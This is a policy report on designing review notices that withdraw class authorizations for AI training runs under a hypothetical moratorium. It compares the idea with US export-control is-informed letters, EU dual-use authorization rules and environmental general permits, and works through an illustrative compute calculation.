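# Notices that require individual review of class-authorized AI training

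## General permissions, individual licenses and the notice that connects them

A moratorium on AI training is a legal halt to building new AI models, usually above some size. A regulator can still allow some kinds of training by issuing a class authorization, which is a standing permission for every activity that meets published conditions, with no application for each case. Training outside the class needs an individual license, which the regulator grants to one named applicant for one described activity after examining it. A review notice is an order that a named developer's training run may no longer rely on the class authorization and needs an individual license.

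Export law already contains orders much like this, including US "is-informed" letters and the European Union's catch-all controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to the AI developer Anthropic. No training moratorium is in force, so the whole arrangement still has to be designed for training.

### What a training run is and how to measure one

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. The training program feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A training run is one such computation from start to finish.

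Regulators need to know what counts as a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes pre-training (the first long pass over a large dataset) and the shorter fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

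The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One such operation is a single piece of arithmetic, say a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP is a total, like the distance on an odometer, while FLOP per second is a speed. The total is easy to work out:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

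The word "sustains" matters because chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but an estimate based on rated speed can easily be twice the true figure. A developer could also cheat by switching to coarser arithmetic and claiming that each operation should count for less. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

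Limits on training count arithmetic as a proxy for what the finished model can do. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the standard reason, that total training compute is a key determinant of a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict before a run what the resulting model will be able to do.

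### A moratorium with permitted classes

Their draft treaty shows how a moratorium might still allow some training. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they start, and place no requirements on smaller runs. (Sixteen H100s at full rated speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross that line by accident.) The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe. For runs in the middle band, an exception could be a presumption of approval, which closely resembles a class authorization.

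Other designs differ on how much prior approval they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would have an authority approve training in advance.

All of this is still only proposed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a domestic version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a model review process in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three other serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. Of these, the MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, but it would require approval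 before a developer releases a model rather than before training starts.

### Why regulators authorize by class, and what gets through

Environmental law has used both approaches for decades. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) contrasts "general permits", which an agency issues for a broad category of activity without considering a particular applicant, with "specific permits", which it tailors to one applicant after gathering the facts. An activity covered by a general permit is lawful unless the agency withdraws approval, whereas one that requires a specific permit is unlawful until the agency approves it.

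The practical attraction of general permits is speed. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction in wetlands and other waters, took an average of 55 days in fiscal 2024 to process a notification under its nationwide class permits and 253 days for a standard individual permit, according to PolicyRisk's *Army Corps Tweaks Permits to Ease Building While Protecting Waters*. Some of that gap surely reflects the projects themselves, since larger and more complicated ones tend to need individual permits. Still, 253 days is a long time in AI, and Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US law would treat restrictions on AI, that administrative procedure may prove too burdensome for such a fast-moving field.

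Class permits have other advantages. The cost of an application is largely fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Biber and Ruhl point out that a general permit can remove much of that cost without loosening the underlying standard. It also gives regulated parties some predictability, because anyone who meets the conditions can go ahead without legal liability. And an agency that does not have to read hundreds of routine applications can concentrate on the unusual ones.

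An agency has to define the class before it has seen the cases. By law, the Corps's general permits may cover only activities that cause minimal environmental harm, yet NRDC objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that one permit renewed in 2026 could authorize oil and gas pipelines hundreds of miles long, crossing hundreds of water bodies. NRDC is an environmental group that takes a side in this dispute, but the problem it describes is a general one. Each crossing may be minor even though the project as a whole warrants individual review.

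This problem would be worse for a class of training runs, first because training methods improve over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training compute does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms let developers keep getting more from the same number of operations. A ceiling that looked cautious when the regulator chose it will, a year or two later, allow stronger models than anyone had in mind.

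The starting model also matters, because a short run on top of an already powerful model can be far more significant than its FLOP count suggests. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, ten times lower (10^23 FLOP), for further training of models that predate their treaty. A class with a single compute ceiling would miss such runs. Conditions about purpose also have gaps, because they rely on the developer's declaration, and even an honest declaration can cover very different things. "Medical technology" could mean a model that reads X-rays or one that designs proteins, and the second might help someone make a toxin.

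If the regulator drew the class more tightly, every developer near the line would have to apply, including the great majority whose runs raise no concern. Biber and Ruhl suggest a rule of thumb: general permits suit activities with low risk and little variation from case to case, specific permits suit activities with high risk and much variation, and anything in between calls for an intermediate design. Small runs for approved purposes vary a great deal, but their average risk is presumably low, since the regulator authorized them as a class. A class authorization with a power to require individual review in particular cases is one such intermediate design.

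But if the authority can require individual review of any training run at any time, a general permission is worth less to everyone who holds it, including developers who never receive a notice. How much less depends mostly on how strict the grounds for a notice are.

### What a review notice does

The closest model outside export law is a US rule on state permits for putting dredged or fill material into protected waters. As reproduced by FindLaw, the rule lets the official in charge require anyone covered by a general permit to apply for an individual one "without revoking the general permit". The official must have a concern about the aquatic environment, but no violation is required. The general permit stops covering the activity once the permit holder is notified, though whatever they did before then stays lawful.

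An agency can require individual review of a class-authorized run only because a class authorization is a permission and not an exemption. Biber and Ruhl describe exemptions as safe harbors, meaning that once an activity qualifies, the agency cannot bring an individual project back into the regulatory program. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives runs below 10^22 FLOP this kind of exemption. The agency also needs to know who should receive a notice. A general permit with no reporting requirement gives it no information about who is using the permit, so a moratorium that relies on review notices needs at least a register of runs.

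An authority has other ways to deal with a run that worries it, and people will confuse them with a notice, sometimes on purpose.

| Act | Whom or what it reaches | What the authority has to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review notice | One run by one developer | This run needs a closer look | The run needs an individual license, which the authority may grant |
| Revoking the class | Everyone who relies on it | The class as a whole is no longer acceptable | All runs in the class need individual licenses |
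| Disqualifying a developer | All runs by one developer | The developer is unfit to use the class | That developer needs a license for every run |
| Punishing a breach | Past conduct by one developer | The developer broke a condition | A fine or other penalty |
| Banning a run | One run | The run is unacceptable on any terms | No license is available |

A notice is hardest to distinguish from a disqualification. Under the US rule on standardized hazardous-waste permits, set out in J. J. Keller's *In what situations may I require a facility owner or operator*, a history of significant non-compliance can make a facility ineligible for the standard permit. A separate paragraph lets the agency require any facility that holds the permit to get an individual one. The facility fills in the same application either way. But while ineligibility can rest on a judgment about the company's record, the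 agency can require an individual permit even from a holder with a clean record.

It is even more important that a notice not imply that the developer has broken a rule. If it did, the authority would need proof of a violation before it could ask for a review, and the developer would have to defend its reputation as well as its run. Worse, the authority could never require review of a run that meets every published condition but is still alarming, which is the case the power exists for. If a developer has breached a condition, the authority can punish the breach and also send a notice if it wants to examine the run.

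Unlike a ban, a notice leaves the outcome open, at least formally. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the run goes from "permitted until prohibited" to "prohibited until permitted". This is harsher than it sounds for a run already under way. Under the dredge-and-fill rule, the permission lapses on notification, so the work has to stop unless the authority arranges something else. If the authority then delays its decision on the application, it has in effect imposed a ban without having to defend one. It therefore helps to treat the hold (an order that a run stop or stay within limits while its review is pending) as a separate decision with its own reasons.

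### An example regime and an example run

The following regime is an illustration. No government has enacted or proposed it, and the figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a country requires an individual license for every AI training run that its one class authorization doesn't cover. Under the class authorization, a developer may start a run as soon as it has registered it, provided that the run uses less than 10^25 FLOP and serves one of three listed purposes: safety evaluation, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The list is borrowed from the exceptions in the draft treaty. This moratorium is fairly permissive, since its compute ceiling is ten times higher than the one at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

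The example run, which is also invented, trains a model that its developer has registered as medical technology. The run uses 8,192 chips for 30 days. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an H100.

- Speed of the whole cluster: 8,192 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Running time: 30 days × 86,400 seconds = 2,592,000 seconds
- Size of the run: 3.28 × 10^18 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP

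That is roughly twice the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025. It is also only 15 percent under the ceiling, so if the developer extended the run by five and a half days, its size alone would take it out of the class.

As for money, assume that a chip costs 2 dollars an hour. Then a day costs 8,192 × 24 × 2 = 393,216 dollars, or about 393,000, and the full 30 days cost about 11.8 million. An individual review at the Corps' average pace of 253 days would last more than eight times as long as the run. (The developer would presumably find other work for the chips in the meantime, so multiplying 253 by the daily cost would overstate the loss.)

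Suppose that partway through the month the authority comes to think it should examine this run. The developer has registered, the run is under the ceiling, and the declared purpose is on the list. Who may send a binding notice, in what form, and on what evidence? A mistaken stop costs the developer up to 393,000 dollars a day in idle chips, while each day of delay adds another 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

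## How a US is-informed letter imposes a license requirement

US export law already settles these questions for shipments of goods, software and technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. BIS can write to a single company and require a license for sales that previously needed none. This order is called an is-informed letter because the rules apply to an exporter that knows of a dangerous use or "is informed" by BIS that it needs a license. BIS has this power under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and first used it on an AI model in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

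### From the Gulf crisis to Part 744

Export controls traditionally rely on exporters checking their products against official lists of sensitive machine tools, chemicals and electronics. This approach fails when a weapons program buys ordinary goods, as Iraq's programs did in the 1980s. In December 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush's administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, and the Commerce Department wrote its main rules the following year. From then on, an exporter could need a license for an unlisted pump or valve if it knew the item was going to a chemical weapons or missile program, or if the government told the exporter it needed one. Such rules, which require a license for unlisted items linked to a specified dangerous use, are called catch-all controls.

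The second condition is that the letter comes from the government, which often learns from intelligence what a foreign buyer intends. An honest exporter has no way of finding this out.

The wording of section 744.2 (on nuclear uses) has changed little since 2003. The version BIS applied that year let it require a license on finding an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, nuclear activities. eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the August 2026 text in the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the same test. One small difference is that the 2003 clause applied where BIS "has determined that" the risk exists, while the current one applies where "there is" such a risk. The older phrase survives in eCFR's *§ 744.17 Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, and BIS treats the two clauses as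 provisions of the same kind, though a lawyer might argue that the newer wording describes a fact that somebody other than BIS can check.

The range of uses has grown much wider. The EAR now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). As BIS (2021) explains, ECRA expressly authorizes the Commerce Secretary to inform persons individually that specific transactions need a license. The 2021 rule added notice clauses for foreign military intelligence and for schemes to get around the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that face license requirements. BIS's June 2026 copy of section 744.1 refers to nine notice clauses, and section 744.23, on supercomputers and chip-making, has a tenth. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed more controls on foreign military and intelligence customers.

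### Section 744.22, paragraph by paragraph

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the armed forces of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. It names Russia's GRU, among other organizations.

Paragraph (a) applies without a letter. It requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is at least partly for one of these organizations or for military equipment that supports them.

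BIS applies a broader definition of "knowledge" than the ordinary one. Knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty and near-certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a company can't protect itself by not asking an obvious question. According to a compliance blog at NYU, this standard has been in the EAR since 1996. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 between the US government and an exporter of chip-design software, in which the BIS settlement depended on both what the company actually knew and what it had "reason to know".

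Paragraph (b) applies regardless of what the exporter knows. BIS may inform even an honest and careful company that specific exports need a license because there is an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, military intelligence. In the example regime, a rule like paragraph (a) would not apply to a developer that had registered its run accurately and knew of no misuse, but a rule like paragraph (b) could.

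The section does not define "unacceptable risk". It sets no minimum probability and does not require BIS to show the exporter any evidence. The word "risk" presumably lets BIS weigh the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood, so a small chance of severe harm could be enough, though the section does not say this.

Paragraph (c) leaves only part of one license exception available, the part for official use by US government personnel and agencies. A commercial exporter therefore has no general permission to rely on after the notice.

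Paragraph (d) requires license applicants to cite section 744.22 and provide everything they know about the military-intelligence use. This is awkward for a company that has received a letter but knows nothing about that use, because the information that prompted the letter is in BIS's files.

Under paragraph (e), BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. An applicant can still get a license, but it must overcome that presumption and may have to rebut evidence it has never seen.

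Other sections leave more room for approval. Under section 744.2, the government weighs factors including whether the item suits the stated use, what assurances the buyer has given and the importing country's record on nonproliferation. Section 744.23 has a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China, a presumption of approval for companies from the US and certain allied countries, and case-by-case review for much of the rest. How much a notice differs from a ban therefore depends mostly on the policy for reviewing license applications. A moratorium regulator could copy the trigger in paragraph (b) word for word and still have a real power of review, as long as it did not also copy paragraph (e).

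### How the notice overrides a general permission

An exporter can lawfully ship without an individual license in two ways. It can use a License Exception, the EAR's version of a class authorization, which permits exports that would otherwise need a license if they meet stated conditions. Or, if no rule requires a license, it can mark the shipment "No License Required" (NLR).

A letter can make both insufficient without revoking either. BIS's *Part 736* sorts the restrictions in the EAR into ten General Prohibitions. License Exceptions normally lift only the first three, which concern what the item is, what it contains or how it was made, and where it is going. The rules in Part 744 fall under General Prohibition Five, on end uses and end users, which a License Exception cannot lift unless the regulations specifically say so. The company's License Exception is therefore still valid after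 the letter, but it does not remove the license requirement the letter imposes.

Section 744.17 is the most plainly drafted. Its prohibitions "supersede any license exception or No License Required (NLR) designation", except for some official government uses. Section 744.23 limits the use of license exceptions to overcome its general prohibition in paragraph (a), but that limit does not mention the notice clause in paragraph (b). Only the default rule in Part 736 prevents a license exception from overriding a notice. A moratorium without a similar default rule would need to state in the notice clause itself that a notice prevails over the class authorization.

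BIS can override NLR because the item is still "subject to the EAR", which leaves it under BIS's authority even when no license is required. This is the more surprising of the two overrides, since an NLR shipment looks like one of Biber and Ruhl's safe harbors. A law can exempt people from applying for permission and still leave their activity under the regulator's authority.

BIS can also act on the general permission directly. Under eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, it may suspend or revoke any License Exception, in whole or in part and without notice, to protect national security or foreign policy interests. A milder option in the same section leaves the exception in place but lets BIS require an exporter to file a notice of a proposed export before using it, which gives the agency a chance to review the export first.

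Goods already on their way get no grace period. Under section 744.1, if a notice arrives while a shipment is in transit, the exporter may not proceed any further without a license. (The list of notice clauses in that rule omits section 744.23, probably by oversight. Section 740.2 separately allows BIS to stop a shipment at any stage.)

### Who may give notice, and on what finding

The notice clauses differ in ways that would matter to a recipient. The table compares section 744.22 with section 744.2, with section 744.6 as BIS wrote it in January 2021 (BIS has since amended it), and with two more recent BIS texts, *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* and *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use*.

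| Notice clause | Use it guards against | Finding that supports a notice | Who signs the written confirmation of an oral notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2(b) | Nuclear weapons and certain other nuclear activities | Unacceptable risk of use or diversion | Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration |
| 744.6(c) | Support by US persons for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence | The activity "could involve" such support | Deputy Assistant Secretary |
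| 744.21(b) | Military use in China, Russia and five other countries | Unacceptable risk of use or diversion | Deputy Assistant Secretary or a designee |
| 744.22(b) | Foreign military intelligence | Unacceptable risk of use or diversion | Not stated |
| 744.23(b) | Supercomputers, advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Unacceptable risk of use or diversion | Deputy Assistant Secretary or a designee |

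All of these clauses except section 744.22 allow individual notice only from the Deputy Assistant Secretary or at that official's direction. The notice can be oral, for instance a telephone call to an exporter whose cargo is about to leave, but written notice must follow within two working days. This is sensible for an emergency because it lets BIS act within minutes while one identifiable official remains answerable for the order. It is unclear why section 744.22 has no such language.

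Unlike the other four sections, Section 744.6 applies to what people do as well as what they ship, so it can cover a service contract or a job even when no one transfers anything subject to the EAR. Of the five, it is the closest to a control on training, which is also an activity. Its threshold also looks lower than the others, since almost any activity "could involve" support for something.

The notice clause in section 744.21 lets BIS require a license by letter for "any item", even though the section's general prohibition for China covers only the items in a specific supplement to the regulations. In 2025, BIS used such a letter to require a license for a raw material for plastics that the prohibition did not cover.

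An exporter who knows of a forbidden use needs a license even if BIS never sends a letter. Sections 744.2, 744.6, 744.21 and 744.23 make clear that the lack of a notice doesn't excuse anyone from the general prohibition. The same follows in section 744.22 because its paragraph (a) does not depend on a notice.

### Letters that warn and letters that bind

BIS guidance from July 2024 describes four kinds of message that the agency sends companies about risky customers. Only the is-informed letter creates a license requirement.

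A supplier-list letter names foreign parties that may be diverting goods. Steptoe's *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks* explains that a company can receive one even if it has never dealt with those parties, and that since March 2024 BIS has used such letters to name suppliers to foreign parties that were diverting goods to Russia. The company should look closely at any transaction with the named parties and resolve the warning signs before going ahead.

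In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company or university to watch for inquiries about particular items or from particular parties. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Issues Guidance Regarding Expectations for Companies and Universities* reports that BIS expects the recipient to refuse, or at least suspend, any order that matches the request and to call the local enforcement office.

A red-flag letter warns a company that one of its own customers may have passed goods on illegally. The recipient has a duty to evaluate the warning, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024).

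An is-informed letter sets out which items or activities need a license, why, and how BIS will review applications. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) notes that a recipient who goes ahead without a license violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties.

The other messages can still have legal consequences. If a company ships after a Project Guardian request without a license and without resolving the warning sign, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor in any later enforcement case. A warning also changes what the company knows. If a red-flag letter gives an exporter good reason to think that a customer supplies the Russian military, and the exporter ships anyway, BIS could argue that the exporter was aware of a high probability of a forbidden use and so needed a license under the general prohibition all along. A regulator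 of AI training could likewise start with a warning and reserve the binding notice for cases where the warning fails or there is no time for one.

### The letters to chip, software and ethane companies

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors five days later and estimated that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China were at risk. Its competitor AMD said it had received a similar requirement for its MI250 chip. The government's stated concern was military use, which is the test in section 744.21.

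Nvidia's requirement also covered any future chip of roughly the A100's performance, so it already resembled a small technical regulation. It was too broad at first, and by September 1 the government had authorized Nvidia to continue the exports needed to finish developing the H100, which Nvidia was developing partly in China.

On October 7, six weeks after the letter, BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a general rule that imposed controls on advanced computing chips and on transactions for supercomputers. The rule applied to every exporter. Until then, the letters had served as a stopgap by immediately halting the most important shipments.

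A year later, the rules came before the letter. In October 2023, BIS published tighter chip rules that would take effect after 30 days. Within a week, the government informed Nvidia that the license requirement applied to its main data-center chips immediately. The delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up, and the notice to the largest supplier removed most of that opportunity.

Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to stay within the published limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license because of the risk that it would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the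 materials. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its MI308 chip under a similar requirement.

Nvidia's case is the closest export precedent for sending a review notice to a training developer who has obeyed every published condition. Nvidia had built a product to fit the rule, and BIS imposed a license requirement on it without publishing a new rule. The case also shows that a license requirement can be more flexible than a ban. In July 2025, Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licenses, and some were issued in August. But officials expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales, which has nothing to do with whether a chip ends up in a supercomputer.

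In May 2025, BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, requiring licenses for sales to China. It sent similar letters to exporters of ethane, a component of natural gas that factories turn into plastics. Enterprise Products Partners, one of the largest ethane exporters, received its letter on May 23. The company asked for emergency authorization to ship three cargoes totaling about 2.2 million barrels, and BIS replied in early June that it intended to refuse. Later that month, BIS allowed the company to load tankers and send them to China, but not to unload them there without further permission. The ships could therefore start the long voyage before BIS made a final decision, and turn back if it refused.

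On July 2, BIS withdrew both sets of letters as the United States and China carried out a trade truce. The requirements had lasted 40 days for the companies that received their letters on May 23. The letters seem to have been bargaining chips, since ethane is unlikely to have become an unacceptable military risk in May and stopped being one by July. The phrase "unacceptable risk" was loose enough to allow this use. BIS did not follow the letters with a general rule, so an exporter who read only the EAR would have seen no change throughout.

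In these cases, a company could lose the right to ship on the day BIS told it, but what followed varied. The 2022 chip letters led to a published rule, the H20 requirement had no published rule when it took effect, and the ethane and software letters ended as part of a trade deal.

### Unequal treatment and rules that nobody can read

A letter binds only its recipient. If two companies sell similar products and only one gets a letter, the other can lawfully take the recipient's customers. This nearly happened with the chip-design letters. Cadence received its letter on May 23, 2025. On May 28, when the press was already reporting the restrictions, Synopsys told analysts that it had not received one. It got its letter the next day and suspended its financial forecasts. For six days, two direct competitors had operated under different rules, and at least one of them could not have known which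 rules applied to the other.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct. Most of what the public knows about the 2022 and 2025 letters comes from the recipients, which had to inform their shareholders of large losses. A private company has no such duty, and a small loss at a public one might never appear in a filing. BIS does not appear to publish even a count of its is-informed letters. The nearest official figure is the 2021 rule's estimate that it would add no more than 40 license applications a year. That figure covers all the rule's requirements, including those that apply without a letter, so it is weak evidence of how many letters BIS sends.

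The usual defense of is-informed letters is that a published rule warns the target and takes months to prepare. The concern about warning is persuasive. A Chinese buyer who reads that a chip will need a license in 30 days has an obvious reason to order as many as possible before then, and the immediate notice to Nvidia in October 2023 addressed that problem. Publicly naming a suspicious customer can also reveal how the government found out about it.

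ECRA weakens the argument about time because it exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule, take public comments and delay its effect. BIS issued the 2021 rule as an interim final rule, before taking comments, though it chose to wait about two months before the rule took effect. BIS still needs time to write good technical thresholds and get other departments to agree to them, but no law requires it to spend months in consultation first.

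BIS also has options between a private letter and a long rulemaking. Section 744.22 lets it give notice through a separate publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 744.21 provides for a public list of military end users. A committee from several departments decides who is on the list, and a listed entity can ask the committee to remove it. An individual letter under the same section needs authorization only from the Deputy Assistant Secretary, and the notice clause gives its recipient no comparable procedure. BIS could send the letter first and publish the requirement once the urgent shipments have stopped, leaving out the customer's name if necessary. It did roughly this with the 2022 chip letters, but none of the notice clauses requires it to publish by a set date.

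## How EU and UK law withdraw a general authorization from one exporter

In the European Union, as in the United States, an authority can make one company apply for a license that its competitors do not need. The US authority tells the exporter that it needs a license. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs dual-use exports from every member state, the authority instead tells the exporter what its goods may be used for, and the license requirement follows automatically. An EU exporter should therefore learn at least which kind of use worries the authority, although these provisions do not entitle it to see the evidence.

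The competent authority, the national body that issues export authorizations in an EU member state, sends the notice. Annex I of the Regulation lists the items that need an authorization to leave the EU. An individual authorization lets one exporter supply one customer, while a global authorization can cover several customers and countries. General authorizations, the EU's version of class authorizations, are open to every exporter that meets their conditions. Member states issue national general authorizations, and Annex II of the Regulation contains eight that apply across the EU.

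### The use, the transaction and the company

Article 4(1) covers items that are not on the control list. An exporter needs an authorization for them once the authority has informed it that they "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part," for one of three uses. The uses are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. This is a catch-all control based on the item's intended use. The nearest US equivalent is a letter that overrides "No License Required".

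Under Article 12(6)(c), an exporter may not use a national general authorization for items if the authority has informed it that the items are or may be intended for one of those same three uses. This restriction applies to the transaction, so the exporter can still use the authorization for its other sales, and the authorization stays in force for all other exporters.

Under Article 12(7), the authority may prohibit an exporter from using Union general authorizations if there is "reasonable suspicion" about its ability to comply with them or with export control law. The test concerns the company, so no particular shipment has to be dangerous. The authority could act, for example, because the exporter's compliance department has stopped checking customers.

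| Provision | Ground | What the exporter loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1) | Unlisted items are or may be intended for a dangerous use | Freedom to export those items without authorization | Apply for an authorization, and export its other unlisted items freely |
| Article 12(6)(c) | Items are or may be intended for a dangerous use | The national general authorization for those items | Apply for an individual authorization, and use the general one for other sales |
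| Article 12(7) | Reasonable suspicion about the exporter's ability to comply | Union general authorizations | Apply for individual or global authorizations |

Article 12(6)(c) is the closest of the three to a review notice. Suppose a company ships a listed component to a foreign factory under a national general authorization. The company has met every condition, but the authority learns that the factory may be passing components to a missile program and tells the company. The company now needs an individual authorization for those components. Nobody has accused it of anything, and its sales to other customers continue as before.

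The legal structure also matches the example regime, in which every training run needs an individual license unless the class authorization covers it. Article 3 already requires an authorization for every listed item, so a notice under Article 12(6)(c) only removes the general permission that satisfied this requirement. A notice under Article 4(1), by contrast, imposes an authorization requirement on an export that would not otherwise need one. A moratorium regulator would need a power like Article 4(1) only for runs outside the licensing system, such as those below the lower threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

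Article 12(7) disqualifies an exporter, so an authority that used it against a careful company because of one worrying customer would be misusing it and doing more damage than necessary.

The word "intended" in the EU formula would work badly for AI training because it describes what somebody plans to do with the goods. A developer and all its customers may have harmless plans for a medical model that could still help a stranger design a toxin, and the authority could hardly inform the developer that anyone intended this. The US phrase "unacceptable risk" would fit better, though the US clauses also tie the risk to a particular use or user.

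### The matching clause in the Union general authorizations

Article 12(6)(c) applies only to national general authorizations, but EU lawmakers wrote a similar clause into the conditions of each Union general authorization. In the version they adopted in 2021, all eight, numbered EU001 to EU008, exclude items once the authority has informed the exporter that the items are or may be intended for a forbidden use.

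The forbidden uses vary by authorization. EU001, which covers most listed items going to close partners such as Japan, Canada and the United States, forbids only the three uses in Article 4(1). So do EU002 (certain items for four countries), EU003 (goods returning after repair), EU004 (temporary exports for trade fairs) and EU006 (chemicals). EU005, on telecommunications, also forbids using interception equipment to violate human rights, democratic principles or freedom of expression.

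EU007 covers software and technology that a company sends to its own subsidiaries and sister companies, and EU008 covers encryption. Both exclude uses connected with human rights violations and any military, police, intelligence or other security use by a government, even where no arms embargo applies to that government's country. The lawmakers presumably thought these products were easier to put to such uses than a repaired machine tool. A moratorium regulator could similarly write a wider ground for notices into the medical class than into the class for self-driving vehicles.

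EU008 also lets a competent authority prohibit one exporter, "for reasons of national security", from using the authorization for any item it covers. This power fits none of the three mechanisms. The authority doesn't need to identify a dangerous use or doubt the exporter's ability to comply. The member state must tell the European Commission and the other member states about its use of this power, which provides some check on a very broad ground.

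The Union general authorizations also carry registration and reporting duties. A user of EU001 must normally notify its authority within 30 days of its first export, although a member state can require notice or registration beforehand. EU007 and EU008 always require registration before the first use, and the exporter must then announce its first export at least 30 days ahead under EU007 and 10 days ahead under EU008. An authority can ask a user of EU008 for technical data on any planned or completed export, including details of the cryptographic algorithms.

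Registration is automatic and does not amount to approval, but it gives the authority the registrant's name and address, and often some time before the activity starts. The example regime requires registration but lets the training run begin immediately afterwards, so the authority would have no time to send a notice before training starts.

### What happens when the exporter knows first

Under Article 4(2) of the EU regulation, an exporter that is "aware" that its unlisted items are intended for one of the dangerous uses must notify the competent authority, which then decides whether the export needs an authorization. In the United States, by contrast, knowledge of this kind creates the license requirement directly.

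Reporting spares the exporter from deciding a difficult legal question alone, and it lets the authority clear a harmless transaction without a full application. But Article 4(2) sets no deadline for the authority's decision and does not expressly require the exporter to wait for it. Even though an exporter that ships before the decision would be taking an obvious risk, a regulator borrowing this model should state that the exporter must wait and limit how long.

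An authority may act when items "are or may be" intended for a dangerous use, but an exporter has to report only if it is aware that they are. None of the Regulation's 22 definitions covers awareness. The US definition of knowledge includes a rule against deliberately avoiding the facts, which gives exporters less room to avoid asking about the intended use.

Article 12(6)(c) and the conditions in Annex II end an exporter's permission under a general authorization as soon as the exporter is aware of a dangerous use, with or without a notice. A moratorium could do the same. A developer that discovered halfway through a run that a customer wanted the model for weapons work would then lose its class authorization at once, even if it had received no notice.

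Article 4(3) lets member states go further and require an authorization if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that unlisted items are or may be intended for one of the uses. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 of the 27 member states have done so, including Italy, Austria and Sweden. Belgium has done so only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11, among them Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not.

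The consequences of a suspicious order therefore depend on where the seller is established. A Swedish company with grounds for suspicion needs an authorization even without a notice, while a German company with the same grounds may export under the Regulation until it receives a notice or becomes aware of the use. The Swedish approach covers more cases without any work by the authority, but companies must judge whether their suspicion is strong enough to require an authorization, and a cautious company will probably apply for some it does not need.

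### Surveillance items and goods in transit

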